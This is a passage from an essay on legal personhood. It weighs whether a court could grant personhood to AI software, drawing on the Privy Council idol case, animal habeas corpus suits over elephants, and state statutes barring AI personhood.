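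Timing remains a difficulty for the theorist. In its 1925 judgment, the Privy Council treated the idol as having been a person for as long as anyone had a reason to ask, not just from the day of the judgment. Judges usually apply their rulings to earlier events in this way, and that looks like recognition of an existing status. For the New Jersey company, the theorist can answer that the law often backdates things, and that treating a lease as valid from the sixteenth does not prove that the company existed on the sixteenth. This answer is strained for the idol, where it is more natural to think that custom had made the idol an owner and that the courts confirmed it.

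The theorist would do better to admit this and claim only that an artificial person needs a source in law, which is usually an act of the state but may be a long-standing custom. This weaker claim would also cover Savigny's ancient towns. It still has consequences for AI, because no community has a settled practice of treating software as an owner.

### An AI system's case in court

Suppose the retired engineer, having failed to stop the deletion of the delivery software, finds a lawyer with a different argument. The lawyer asks the judge to make the software a person by developing the common law, rather than claiming that it already is one. She is asking for a grant of personality from a court instead of a legislature.

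A Utah judge asked to recognise an AI as a legal person would have to refuse unless the ban were unconstitutional. In Idaho the result would almost certainly be the same. In Tennessee and North Dakota the definitions would defeat any argument based on a statute that gives rights to a "person". They do not mention the common law, but a judge would probably follow them there too. Elsewhere in the United States, and in England, no rule makes the request incoherent, and on the broad version of the theory a sufficiently senior court may have the power to grant it.

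The judge would still have less existing law, practice and organisation to rely on than the judges in the earlier cases. The idol had centuries of worship and a family of managers. The temple had the law of Tamil Nadu, the union had an Act of Parliament along with officers and funds, and the New Jersey company was two days short of its certificate. Each court completed or accepted an arrangement that others had largely made. The Uttarakhand judges created more of the arrangement themselves. The state government then raised questions about floods and boundaries, which resemble the questions about who insures the software and who pays when its money runs out.

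American judges have been cautious even with animals, whose capacity to suffer is not in doubt. The law firm Duane Morris (2023) quotes a Colorado trial judge who dismissed a suit on behalf of five zoo elephants, saying that anyone seeking to expand legal rights should go to the legislature. The state's Supreme Court agreed in 2025 that the suit could not proceed. In a passage that the Nonhuman Rights Project quotes with dismay, it held that an animal cannot use habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated" it may be. That reasoning offers little support to a lawyer who would argue for the delivery software's personhood on the basis of its intelligence.

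In 2026 an appeals court in Hawaii likewise held that two elephants, Mari and Vaigai, were not "persons" who could use habeas corpus, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *NhRP Executive Director's Reflections on Animal Rights Awareness Week*. *Animal Rights Activists Ask Court to Treat Elephants Like Humans* (Charles, 2026) reports that the case was before the state's Supreme Court by October. A ruling for the elephants would show that an American court can extend at least one right of persons to a non-human without a statute. Lawyers for AI systems would surely cite it.

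Liebman thinks judges are wrong to keep referring questions of legal personhood to legislatures. The common law is the judges' responsibility, and the debates in Idaho and Utah give little reason to think legislators will handle the subject better. His argument is stronger for an elephant than for software. A judge can order a zoo to send an elephant to a sanctuary, and the order is complete when the elephant arrives. An order making software an owner would leave the surrounding rules to be settled in later lawsuits, and the losing parties would bear the losses caused by any gaps.

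A lawyer for an AI system would have a much stronger case if another country's legislature had already made the system a legal person. If the system then sued in England over a contract, the judge would not have to create a legal person or decide whether software can think. *Bumper Development* would be the obvious precedent, and the argument would be about whether accepting such a claimant offended English public policy. Utah's statute would settle the matter there, because it forbids recognising AI personhood as well as granting it. Tennessee's definition of "person" was not written with foreign legal persons in mind, so its courts would have to decide whether a machine excluded by that definition could still appear before them as a person.
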